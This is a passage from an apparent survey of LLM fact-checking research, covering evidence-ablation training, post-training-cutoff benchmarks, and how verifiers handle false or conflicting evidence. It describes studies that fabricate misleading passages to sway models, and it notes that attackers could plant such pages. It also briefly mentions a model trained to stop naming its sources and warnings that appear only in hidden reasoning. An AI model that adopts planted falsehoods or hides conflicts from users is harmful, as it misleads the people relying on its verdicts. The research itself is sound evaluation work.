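The scores compare accuracy before and after the deletions. Let *a*₀ be accuracy with the full list and *aᵣ* the share of claims that still get the original correct verdict after *r* deletions. The share of accuracy kept is *gᵣ* = *aᵣ* / *a*₀. Deng and colleagues report 1 − *g*₁ as "immediate sensitivity" and 1 − *g*₄ as "end-state retention". The second name is confusing because a high value means the verifier kept little of its accuracy. The table gives *g*₁ and *g*₄ on FEVER.

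| Verifier | Accuracy with full list | Kept after first deletion | Kept after fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL | 96% | 1% | 0% |

For example, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 83% of the claims before any deletions and still gave the correct verdict on about 47% after the first deletion. The last two rows show versions of that model trained further on FEVER.

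The FEVER results do not establish Deng and colleagues' conclusion that models without this training rely more on their memory than on the evidence. Three of the four such models lost more than half their accuracy after the first deletion, and the remaining sentences may have justified some of the verdicts that survived.

### What an unchanged verdict shows

Suppose a verifier has to check the true claim "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932". Two sentences on the list give that date, one about the first traffic and the other about the mayor cutting the ribbon at the opening. The rest describe the bridge's length and colour. The table shows how four invented verifiers would respond. All but the first have memorised the date.

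| How the verifier works | Both dated sentences | One deleted | Both deleted | Both changed to 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text and has no memory of the bridge | True | True | Unknown | False |
| Reads the text, and uses memory if the text gives no date | True | True | True | False |
| Always uses memory | True | True | True | True |
| Uses memory if a sentence mentions the opening, otherwise answers Unknown | True | True | Unknown | True |

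After one deletion, all four verifiers keep their verdict, even the one with no memory of the bridge, because the other sentence is enough evidence. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem of repeated evidence. The same problem arises when a verifier first cites the wrong sentence, because the program then leaves the real evidence on the list.

Deleting both sentences still does not distinguish the verifier that uses memory only when evidence is missing from the one that always uses memory. Both answer True after the deletion, although the first used the evidence when it was there. An unchanged verdict therefore shows that the verifier did not need the deleted sentences to reach it, but not that the verifier ignored them when they were present. Changing the date does distinguish the two, but an unchanged verdict is still ambiguous in that test, because a real model might read the false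 date and reject it.

The last verifier in the table passes the deletion test perfectly without using the date in the text, so a switch to Unknown also doesn't prove that a verifier has read the evidence.

### Training a verifier to depend on evidence

REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning) turns the deletion test into a training method. The model sees each claim *c* twice. With the full list *S*, it should give the correct verdict *l*\* and the evidence sentences *E*\*. With those sentences deleted, it should answer Unknown and cite nothing. Training minimizes

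−log P(*l*\*, *E*\* | *c*, *S*) − log P(Unknown, ∅ | *c*, *S* without *E*\*).

The first term is small when the model is likely to give the right answer with the evidence, and the second is small when the model is likely to answer Unknown without the evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to justify each verdict, but not every sentence that could justify it. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other models look for more evidence and added the sentences that most of the models chose.

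Training with REAL changed Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour a great deal. After the first deletion, the model kept 1% of its accuracy on FEVER and 4% to 8% on three datasets it had not trained on: SciFact, Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID. The ordinary fine-tuned version kept 89%, but it is a weak comparison. The researchers left out claims whose correct verdict was Unknown, so that version had no training examples with that answer. This may explain much of why it kept so high a share of its accuracy.

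REAL's verdicts were no more accurate than those from ordinary fine-tuning. REAL scored 95.7% against 96.2% on FEVER, and 74.9% against 84.5% on Climate-FEVER. It did better on SciFact, with 84.9% against 68.6%, when a verdict counted as correct only if it came with at least one correct evidence sentence. That gain came from the evidence sentences added in training, since training with them but without the deletion examples gave 86.2%.

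It is also unclear whether REAL teaches a model to read the evidence or only to detect when it is missing. If the model's memorized facts are correct, the training rewards the last verifier in the bridge example as much as the one that reads the text. Tests with altered evidence would help distinguish these two verifiers.

Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory inside the models. They recorded which neurons, a model's basic computing units, were active when the model judged claims from evidence and when it judged them from general knowledge. For each condition, they kept the most active neurons that together made up 90% of the total activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%, and the researchers attribute the neurons found only in the general-knowledge set to knowledge from training. However, the two prompts also differed in instructions and length, which alone could change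 which neurons were active. The analysis also does not show that any of these neurons affected a verdict. A more direct test would be to switch them off and check whether verdicts changed.

### Claims too recent to remember

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on news from after their training, so that they can't answer from memory. The first edition covers 737 events from November 2025, and the training data of GPT-5.2, one of the newest models tested, ended in August 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 4,392 claims about the events, and the researchers checked them. About a third of the claims are labelled Real, a third Fake and a third Ambiguous, which correspond to True, False and Unknown.

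For each claim, the verifier gets the headlines, with their sources and dates, that were available by one of three dates: three days before the event made the news, the day it did, or three days after. Xu and colleagues score each verdict against a truth-based key, which uses the claim's final label, and an evidence-based key, whose labels change with the date. At the earliest date, the correct evidence-based verdict is Unknown for 84% of the claims.

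| Model | Three days after: accuracy, final labels | Three days before: accuracy, final labels | Three days before: accuracy, evidence-based labels | Three days before: macro-F1, evidence-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 82.1% | 52.3% | 66.7% | 54.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.8% | 55.8% | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.0% | 51.9% | 68.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3% | 47.6% | 80.7% | 64.2% |
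| Qwen3 32B | 71.9% | 45.2% | 82.8% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 44.9% | 23.7% | 33.5% |

Accuracy on the final labels was 25 to 30 points higher with the latest evidence than with the earliest. The claims were the same and the models could not have memorised the outcomes, so the increase is good evidence that they used the headlines.

The early scores need careful interpretation because a program that always answered Unknown would score 84.2% on the evidence-based labels, more than any model in the table. Its macro-F1 would be only 30.5%, less than half that of GPT-5.2. Llama 3.3 70B did poorly because it often answered True or False without enough evidence.

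Some correct early verdicts cannot have come from the evidence. A verifier that always gave the verdict justified by the early headlines would match the final label on 49.3% of the claims, but gpt-oss-120b matched it on 55.8%. Xu and colleagues attribute such scores largely to prior beliefs and to guesses about which claims sound plausible. The wording of the claims may also have helped, because o4-mini wrote the three kinds of claim under different instructions. It had to invent details such as numbers and quotations for false claims, and could present a public figure's private motive as fact for ambiguous ones. Testing verifiers on the claims without any evidence would measure how much the wording reveals about the label.

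The researchers also simulated a model that had seen the answers in training by training Qwen3 30B on the benchmark's claims and labels. Its accuracy with the latest evidence rose from 77.0% to 99.9%. When they replaced the names in the claims and evidence with fictional ones, its accuracy fell to 84.8%, while the accuracy of a version that had not seen the answers fell from 77.0% to 71.4%. The larger drop is a warning sign of memorisation, but changing the names did not remove the benefit of memorisation, since the trained model still scored 13 points higher.

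When GPT-5.2 failed to give the correct verdict, it usually answered Unknown or gave no answer. Of the 1,390 claims that the evidence refuted on the day of the headlines, it labelled 83.2% False, 10.6% Unknown and only three claims True. It gave no answer for the other 6.0%.

### Larger models and more roles on the same evidence

Caution also determined the results when Pavlíček and colleagues gave several systems identical evidence. Of the 300 AVeriTeC claims they used, 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. Each claim came with its annotated evidence mixed with passages written for other claims, usually eight passages in all. No system could search for more, so differences in retrieval could not affect the scores.

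The researchers compared three ways to use more computation: a larger model, a majority vote over five readings with the passages in different orders, and a multi-role procedure called a Tribunal. In the Tribunal, two roles propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes without being told which side it was meant to support. The program derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or returns Unknown if none do.

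| System | Correct, of 300 | Verdicts other than Unknown | Share of those correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, Qwen3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Tribunal, Qwen3.5 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% |

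The 27B model was ten points less accurate than the 9B model (95% interval 4.7 to 15.3 points). Its verdicts other than Unknown were right slightly more often than the 9B model's, but it gave far fewer of them. One claim was that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences without naming the men. The 9B model answered True, as the annotators had, while the 27B model answered Unknown because the names were missing.

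The 27B model arguably followed its instructions more closely, since the prompt required evidence for the whole claim. The researchers had also developed that prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models and switched off their reasoning output. The result therefore does not show that larger models are worse at reading evidence. A prompt that matched the annotators' standard more closely might have removed the difference.

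Extra readings helped a little. A vote of five readings gained 3.3 points over a single reading (interval 0.3 to 6.7). Using the 9B Tribunal's verdict when it reached one, and the single reading otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts. This was almost the same as the vote and took a similar amount of compute. On its own, the Tribunal did worse than a single reading because it reached no verdict on 132 claims.

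The choice of auditor mattered most in the Tribunal. Replacing a 9B auditor with a 27B one, or the reverse, changed whether the verdict was correct for 19% to 20% of claims. Changing the size of the model in the other roles did so for only 8% to 10%, about as much as reordering the passages did for the 9B model. The program's rules also blocked some correct verdicts. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. Both Qwen models and Gemma answered False on their own, but every Tribunal returned Unknown. In the 27B Tribunal, the auditor also found that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule rejected the comparison because the claim did not specify a period.

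When these systems had the evidence, they were therefore limited largely by how much proof they required before answering True or False. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* found similar caution in Qwen3 8B. Its True answers were right 94% of the time, but it labelled 34% of supported claims Unknown. Some of those Unknown labels may have been justified, because the five retrieved sentences did not always include the evidence.

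In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5 9B gave 153 correct verdicts other than Unknown with the annotated evidence and 27 without it, so at least 126 of the 153 depended on the evidence. However, the prompt prohibited answering from memory. If memory had been allowed, the model might have given some of those 126 verdicts without the evidence.

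## Relevant evidence that points to the wrong verdict

A search can return conflicting evidence, such as a false passage that addresses the claim directly. A verifier that always follows its evidence will then give the wrong verdict. If it always relies on its training instead, the false passage won't affect its verdict, but no evidence can correct its mistakes.

### How researchers make false evidence

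Most tests start with an accurate passage and change it. Suppose a passage gives 1932 as the year the fictional Harrow Bridge opened. The simplest changes are to swap a name, date or number ("opened in 1934") or add a negation ("did not open in 1932"). A language model can also write a new passage, such as a news report about strikes that delayed the opening until 1934.

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, used both swaps and rewrites. They collected 10,866 claims from PolitiFact, Snopes and QuanTemp (a set of numerical claims) and had GPT-4o alter the evidence. One true claim was that tax loopholes reward companies for moving jobs overseas. The original passage mentioned a deduction for moving a plant abroad, and the rewritten one described tax credits for companies that invest at home.

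Some altered passages are irrelevant to the claim rather than contradicting it. For example, one claim in the paper is that Russian troops captured a village in Ukraine's Sumy region in 2025. After names and dates were swapped, its passage describes a 2026 offensive launched from Germany into Poland. Three annotators checked 100 altered passages and judged 88% to be misleading in the intended way. Most models resisted swapped names better than rewritten passages. Failed swaps probably don't explain this, because swaps passed the annotators' check slightly more often than rewrites (90% against 86%).

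In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) created more elaborate falsehoods by having language models play several roles and refine fabricated evidence over repeated rounds. The results include invented expert statements, anecdotes and supposed leaks that a model cannot disprove.

### Prior verdicts in the PAVE test

How a verifier should react to a passage depends partly on what it would have answered without one. Sun and colleagues therefore designed a test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), which first asks the model about each claim repeatedly without evidence. The main results use ten runs. A model is confident about a claim if it gives the same verdict every time, and uncertain otherwise. Together with whether the verdict is correct, this gives four states, listed here with the paper's names for them:

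| | Correct without evidence | Wrong without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict every time | Known-Knows | Known-Unknows |
| Verdict varies | Unknown-Knows | Unknown-Unknows |

The model then judges the claim again with a passage that disagrees with its prior verdict. If that verdict was correct, the passage is false. If it was wrong, the passage is the accurate original. Two rates summarise the results:

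- The *correction rate* (CR) is the share of wrong prior verdicts that the model corrects after reading accurate evidence.
- The *persistence rate* (PR) is the share of correct prior verdicts that the model keeps after reading false evidence.

False evidence overturns a correct verdict at a rate of 1 − PR. Subtracting this from the correction rate gives the *Margin*:

Margin = CR − (1 − PR) = CR + PR − 1.

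A perfect verifier has a Margin of 1. A verifier that ignores all evidence has a Margin of 0, because it keeps every correct verdict but corrects no wrong ones (0 + 1 − 1). The Margin is also 0 for a verifier that follows all evidence, which corrects every wrong verdict but abandons every correct one (1 + 0 − 1), and for one that flips a coin. A Margin near zero therefore doesn't distinguish between these behaviours, and the two rates have to be read separately.

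Sun and colleagues tested seven models, all small or now well behind the best available. The rates below are calculated from the published shares of correct and wrong verdicts before and after the models were given the evidence.

| Model | Correct without evidence | PR | CR | CR + PR − 1 | Published Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64% | 70% | 43% | +0.14 | +0.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 55% | 52% | +0.07 | +0.085 |
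| Phi-4 | 42% | 49% | 53% | +0.02 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 51% | 32% | −0.17 | −0.115 |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 62% | 27% | −0.11 | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 40% | 27% | −0.33 | −0.521 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 31% | 34% | −0.36 | −0.661 |

The last two columns differ because the published figure is the sum of two Margins, one for confident verdicts and one for uncertain ones, so it can range from −2 to +2. For DeepSeek-v3, the two Margins are 0.125 and 0.110. The model was uncertain about only 7% of the claims, but those claims account for almost half its score. Pooling all the claims preserves most of the ranking, although Mistral 7B moves ahead of Qwen3 32B.

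Qwen3 32B was the most accurate model without evidence, but false passages overturned about half of its correct verdicts. Its rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for persistence on confident verdicts, so its ranking is uncertain. Mistral 7B's figures should also be read with caution because, without evidence, it was right on only 15% of the claims, far below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way choice.

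All seven models corrected their errors more often when they had been uncertain than when they had been confident. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 58% and 25%. All but Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 8B also kept correct verdicts more often when they had been confident.

### Why the Margins are so low

Four of the seven models have a clearly negative Margin, a worse score than they would get by ignoring the evidence. This could mean that false text persuades these models more easily than true text. But the accurate evidence may be part of the cause, because some of it is barely relevant to the claim. For example, one false claim is that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. According to the accurate passage, Romney signed the law almost five years earlier and it became a blueprint for federal legislation. The passage doesn't cover the state's finances, so a model that had wrongly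 judged the claim true had little reason to change its verdict.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Llama 3 8B corrected 74% of its confident errors on 3,000 health claims from PUBHEALTH, compared with 31% in the main test. Its persistence barely changed, and its published Margin rose from −0.661 to −0.007. The Margin therefore depends heavily on the claims and passages, so a single figure does not describe a model's behaviour in general.

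The test also leaves out cautious answers, because Sun and colleagues removed cases in which a model refused to give a verdict, and the prompt allowed only "support" or "refute". A verifier whose memory contradicts a passage could reasonably answer "Unknown", but PAVE cannot measure how often a model would do so. Models that refuse often may also have been tested on easier claims than other models, because the claims they refused did not count.

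Sun and colleagues ran a second experiment on 3,995 true claims about events from 2024 and 2025. For each model, they kept only claims about events after its training that it had judged wrongly without evidence. They then gave the model accurate passages. Llama 3 8B corrected 97% of its verdicts, Qwen3 32B 89% and DeepSeek-v3 57%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 corrected only about a quarter. Sun and colleagues conclude that models generally accept new information more readily than they revise mistaken beliefs, though Gemini and Phi-4 did the opposite. Because every claim was true, a model that answered "support" whenever it received a passage would have scored 100%. Llama 3 8B's result may therefore reflect a tendency to agree with claims that come with a passage.

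Larger models may do better. Across four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the Margin rose with size and reached +0.50 for the largest.

### Reversing the stance of the evidence

A simpler test gives a verifier the same claim with a supporting passage and then with a refuting one. Amirshahi (2026) applied this test to five models in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. The claims came from Check-COVID, a benchmark of scientific claims about the pandemic, and Emergent, a collection of rumours investigated by journalists. The models often reversed their verdicts on both datasets when the stance of the evidence changed.

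Whether a reversal is an error depends on which verdict is labelled correct. Amirshahi treats frequent reversals as a weakness, because they suggest that a model repeats the stance of its documents without judging whether they are credible. In the VitaminC tests, Schuster and colleagues counted reversals as successes, because each version of a passage warranted a different verdict. Verdicts that change with the order of the documents are harder to defend, because reordering leaves the evidence the same. Amirshahi also found that order affected verdicts when models received two documents.

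The thesis also covers an experiment on health questions, first described in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025). The questions came from a search-engine evaluation in which assessors had labelled real documents as helpful or harmful. The researchers added misleading documents generated by language models. Some inverted facts in helpful documents, and others made subtler changes. They also varied whether the user's question presupposed the right answer, the wrong answer or neither.

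The six models tested agreed with the correct answer almost every time when they were given helpful documents. Agreement could fall to nearly zero when the documents were misleading and written from scratch. Adding even one helpful document to an otherwise misleading set improved the answers substantially. The models also resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other false health claims. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that safety training is the reason, but their experiment did not vary that training.

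Harmful advice of this kind can also mislead a model that clearly knows the right answer. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to medical questions that models had answered correctly, and the models then abandoned those answers.

### Should a verifier follow false evidence?

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma in medicine, where a model should generally stick to the documents it receives, but those documents may contradict what it has learned or its safety rules. There is reason to resist such documents because anyone can publish a false page, and a verifier that believes every page lets whoever writes one control the verdict.

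One reason for a model to follow evidence that contradicts its memory is that its memory stops when its training ends. If a country has since elected a new president, an accurate news report will contradict the model's memory. The model may be unable to distinguish this report from a false one that contradicts a correct memory. A model that always favors its memory will reject the false report, but also the accurate one.

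Many prompts require the verifier to rely on the evidence rather than its own knowledge. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* forbids outside knowledge, and the one in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of medical claims, limits the verifier to the claim, the passages and information about their sources. A verifier that uses its own knowledge to reject a false passage violates these instructions, even if its verdict is true.

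Some models don't reliably follow a supplied reference when it conflicts with their memory. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers against a reference answer, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a wrong one. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference, even when the reference was wrong. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen wrong ones. The models often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement agreed with the model's memory, so the models could do the task and the main problem was the conflict with memory.

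Models vary in how often they fail to follow a supplied answer. GPT-5 did much better, with its accuracy on the same questions falling only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Its largest drop on any of the four datasets was 2.8 points. Reasoning before answering also seemed to help. Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version's fell from 99.0% to 85.2%.

How much false evidence a search returns also matters. Suppose a verifier is right on a share *p* of claims before it sees evidence, and a share *q* of the passages it receives are false. Suppose too that every passage clearly points to True or False, and that the verifier keeps its verdict when a passage agrees with it. Its accuracy is then

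*p* × [(1 − *q*) + *q* × PR] + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × CR.

The first part counts correct prior verdicts that the model keeps, and the second counts wrong ones that it corrects using accurate evidence. Ignoring all evidence gives an accuracy of *p*, and following all of it gives 1 − *q*. The table compares these two policies with DeepSeek-v3's rates in PAVE, using the model's prior accuracy of 64% throughout.

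| Verifier | 10% of passages false | 40% false | 60% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all evidence | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Obeys all evidence | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-v3's rates | 76% | 66% | 59% |

The first two verifiers have the same Margin of 0, but their accuracy can differ by 26 points. DeepSeek-v3's rates beat both simple policies only when between about 31% and 45% of the passages are false. Its low correction rate may partly reflect weak evidence, so the model could do better with clearer passages. Still, when a search returns mostly accurate pages, resisting the evidence too much causes more wrong verdicts than it prevents.

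A verifier could also decide case by case whether to use the evidence. Sun and colleagues propose comparing how stable a model's answers are with and without it. The model judges the claim several times each way, and each run gives a probability *p* that the claim is true. Instability is the entropy of the average probability minus the average entropy of the separate runs, where entropy is H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

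For example, if two runs with evidence give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1. Each run has an entropy of 0.469, so the instability is the difference, 0.531. If both runs without evidence give 0.9, their instability is 0. The evidence made the answers much less stable, so the method keeps the verdict the model gave without it.

Sun and colleagues tested the method with equal weight on false and accurate evidence, where following every passage would score 50%. It scored between 57% and 63% on six models. They compared it with eight existing methods on three of the models and with five on the other three, and it scored highest on four of the six. The gain is modest, and the method fails when a persuasive false passage leads a model to the same wrong verdict every time, because it then treats the passage as reliable.

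### Reporting the disagreement

A verifier that may return more than one label can also give the verdict that the evidence warrants and add that the evidence contradicts what the model learned in training. The reader then knows to check the passage. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent models do this unprompted: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 27B.

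Luo and colleagues started with 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model wrote documents arguing for the wrong answer, in styles ranging from a social media post to a scientific article. In the first experiment, the tested models received a question with an encyclopedia-style document and had to justify their choice in a few sentences. The researchers also used two existing sets of false documents.

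The models chose the document's wrong answer in most cases on every set except one, whose claims were obviously absurd. Newer models are still susceptible to false evidence, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the correct answer more often than the other three. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. When a model mentioned one, it was much more likely to keep the correct answer. The most common failure was adopting the false answer without comment, but Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes pointed out the conflict and still chose the false answer.

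Warnings about the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning of Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen than in their justifications for the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning, so their users would not see warnings that appear only there. Claude's warnings appeared more often in the justification.

In a second experiment, the models had to use the false document for a practical task, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Nearly all responses flagged the least plausible documents, but only about 25% flagged the most plausible ones. Warnings were therefore rarest for the errors that readers would be least likely to notice themselves. The tested models, not experts, rated the documents' plausibility, so the scores reflect what looked convincing to a model.

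The results of Lee and colleagues fit this pattern. Their judges followed a wrong reference more readily when it was plausible, such as the name of a different famous goalkeeper, than when it was a randomly chosen name. Models seem to resist false text mainly when it is obviously false, whether or not the task requires them to resist it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put false statements in a section of the prompt labelled as facts. When an unmodified Qwen3 8B answered as if one of them were true, it almost always said where the statement came from. This is a weaker form of disclosure, because it tells the reader that the answer depends on the prompt but not that the model has reason to think the statement false.

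Training can remove even that warning by making a model less likely to name its sources. Sutradhar and Roger wanted models that would accept false facts in safety tests, so they trained Qwen3 8B on documents written as if thousands of false statements were true. On simple questions about new false statements, the share of answers that used the statement without naming its source rose from 9% to 86%. Retraining a verifier may therefore change how often it names its sources.

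### Real pages and invented conflicts

Most of these experiments use text that someone wrote or altered to be false, which may be quite different from ordinary search results. In the 2024 DRUID study, Hagström and colleagues compared text from the web with CounterFact and ConflictQA, two widely used sets of artificial conflicts. For each fact-checked claim, they took the summary from the fact-checking site and up to four passages from Google and Bing results, giving 5,490 pairs of claim and passage.

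Artificial passages are usually blunt. A typical CounterFact passage states that the capital of Japan is Stockholm. One real claim in DRUID was that blood pressure apps can replace a cuff. A search returned an article saying that an app still in testing could essentially replace one. The article is hedged and covers only one app, but a careless verifier could treat it as proof. About half of the passages in DRUID had no clear stance or did not contain enough information to settle the claim, whereas the artificial datasets are built on the assumption that every passage settles its claim.

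The comparison also tested how Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B used the text. The models sometimes moved away from the answer that a passage supported when the passage was artificial, but rarely when it was real. Hagström and colleagues conclude that artificial datasets exaggerate the effect of conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, which are rare in retrieved text. No single property of a passage, such as its length or how hard it was for the model to predict, explained when models failed to use it.

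PAVE is closer to real use than CounterFact because it alters evidence for real claims, but like CounterFact, it gives every model a passage meant to contradict the model's prior verdict. Its rates apply to cases where such a conflict arises, which may happen only occasionally in a search. To predict a verifier's accuracy in use, we would also need to know how often its searches return false pages and how convincing those pages are.

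In the Waterloo experiments, documents that a language model wrote from scratch did more damage than harmful pages already on the web. Tests with such artificial documents probably overstate the danger from ordinary misinformation, but they may be a better guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can use the same tools to write pages for a verifier to find.

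## Sources that disagree with each other

A search can return *mixed evidence*, in which some passages support the claim and others refute it. Neither True nor False fits every passage, so a verifier should choose between them only if it has a reason to prefer one side. Otherwise, it should report the disagreement. Some benchmarks offer a fourth verdict, Conflicting, for that purpose.

### Which disagreements can a verifier resolve?

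Passages often seem to disagree because they describe different times or different things. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reports several such cases from web searches. For the question of whether Florida panthers are on the brink of extinction, one page described falling numbers and another a recent recovery, so the pages' dates help settle the question. For the question of whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one page reported a health risk from erythritol and another called xylitol safe. These two pages do not contradict each other, and nobody can judge the claim without knowing which sweetener it refers to.

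A verifier can resolve other conflicts by comparing the quality of the sources. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over remarks by the French president. The Mehr News Agency, which a media-rating site lists as untrustworthy, carried the story. The BBC reported that Pogba called it fake and planned to take legal action. A verifier has good reason to prefer the BBC's report, which also gives Pogba's own account.

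Some disagreements remain after all these checks. For example, two equally careful trials of a drug, in similar patients, may reach opposite results. The verdict should then be Conflicting, or Unknown if the test doesn't offer that label, because a verdict based on only one trial would leave the reader unaware of the other.

When a claim has several parts, the evidence can seem to conflict even if the sources agree. In *CoVer*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a post claiming that a new study linked COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. The evidence may confirm the rise in deaths but refute the link to vaccines. By ordinary logic, a claim with a false part is false, but some instructions call for the verdict Conflicting.

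### Early tests of conflicting passages

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ECON*, had a language model write passages that supported different answers to the same question, then asked other models whether pairs of passages conflicted. With sentence-length passages, GPT-4 was right 92% of the time when it reported a conflict, but it found only 66% of the conflicts, and GPT-3.5 found 20%. In a separate test using passages of four facts each, GPT-4 detected 71% of conflicts when one fact differed and 98% when two did.

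Cheng and colleagues also gave 120 conflicting pairs to Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku and asked them to answer the question. Sonnet chose one side without a reasonable explanation in 24% of cases, and Haiku in 38%. Both did this more often when they had favoured one of the two answers before seeing the passages.

Wan and colleagues studied which answer models choose when sources conflict. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs controversial yes-or-no questions with real web pages on both sides. They showed models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 two opposing paragraphs, in both orders because order affects the answer, and counted how often the models agreed with each paragraph. The models agreed with a paragraph more often when the researchers added a line saying that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or rewriting the paragraph in a neutral tone had little effect or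 made the models agree with it less often. The models therefore responded more to apparent relevance than to some of the signs of credibility that people use. However, they could answer only Yes or No, so the test could not show whether they would otherwise have reported the disagreement.

### Offering the verdict Conflicting

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave models that option. The main test used 285 AVeriTeC claims: 150 labelled Conflicting, 50 supported, 50 refuted and 35 without enough evidence. Each model received the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a search that missed one side could not explain a wrong verdict. A *Cherry-pick Override* is a verdict of True or False on a claim labelled Conflicting.

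Xu first gave the models only three labels: True, False and Unknown. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered True or False on 84.0% of the Conflicting claims. A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, deciding by majority vote, did so on 88.7%. Some scoring schemes accept Unknown for such claims, but the models rarely chose it.

When Xu added the label Conflicting, the panel answered True or False on only 28 of the 150 claims (18.7%) and Conflicting on 116. At the same time, Xu expanded the prompt with descriptions of four situations that call for Conflicting, a ban on reducing such cases to False, and three worked examples, all with the answer Conflicting.

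Xu then tested four other models individually, with their reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The next table shows how often each model answered True or False on Conflicting claims under three versions of the prompt. The shorter version kept the definition of Conflicting and the instruction not to reduce it to False, but dropped the list of situations and the examples. The neutral version described each label in one clause. The last column shows how often each model answered True or False on the 35 claims that lacked enough evidence, with the full instructions.

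| Model | Full instructions | Shorter version | Neutral version | Claims lacking evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | about 34% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 61.7% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 46.7% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

With the neutral prompt, every model chose a side on about six in ten of the Conflicting claims, so the label alone was not enough to make these models report most conflicts. Adding a definition and a direct instruction halved how often the GPT and Claude models chose a side, but the other two models also needed the examples or the list of situations to achieve this.

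The full instructions also produced more false Conflicting verdicts on claims whose evidence all pointed the same way. Compared with the neutral prompt, the increase ranged from 2 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 15 for Mistral Small 4. Xu writes at one point in the discussion that the full instructions reduced these errors, but the paper's table and another passage show that they increased them.

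False Conflicting verdicts matter more when mixed evidence is rare. AVeriTeC's development set has 38 Conflicting claims and 427 that are supported or refuted. If GPT-5.6 Terra's rates held there, the full instructions would prevent about 13 unwarranted True or False verdicts but add about 38 false Conflicting ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the two effects would roughly cancel out. A prompt that does well in a test where more than half the claims are Conflicting could therefore lower accuracy on an ordinary set of claims.

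### Is the problem specific to conflict?

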